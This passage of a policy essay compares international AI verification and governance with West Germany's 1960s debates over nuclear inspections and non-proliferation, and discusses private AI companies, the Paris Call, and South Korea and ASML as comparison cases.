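AI verification is also at an earlier stage. Euratom and the IAEA both had working inspectors when Bonn was arguing about them in 1967. The Paris signatories are still promising to establish a common framework for evaluation, so the allies have neither an inspectorate to defend nor established rules to bargain over.

Private companies hold most AI technology, and their governments do not always speak for them. Bonn could promise inspectors access to every West German nuclear plant, but France or the Netherlands cannot bind a company in California by signing an agreement. An ally without a leading developer would mostly be giving up a future option, much as Bonn gave up a bomb that it was not building. Companies also signed the Paris Call when their own government did not, which had no counterpart in 1968.

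West Germany is only one case, and an extreme one. Few allies have ever depended so heavily on the United States or faced so much suspicion from their neighbours. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, has neither problem. South Korea may be a better comparison, since it relies on American troops for protection against a nuclear-armed neighbour, and its largest chipmakers need Washington's permission to equip their factories in China. If Washington ever asks Seoul to accept limits on its own AI, the West German experience will be more relevant than it is to the dispute over ASML.
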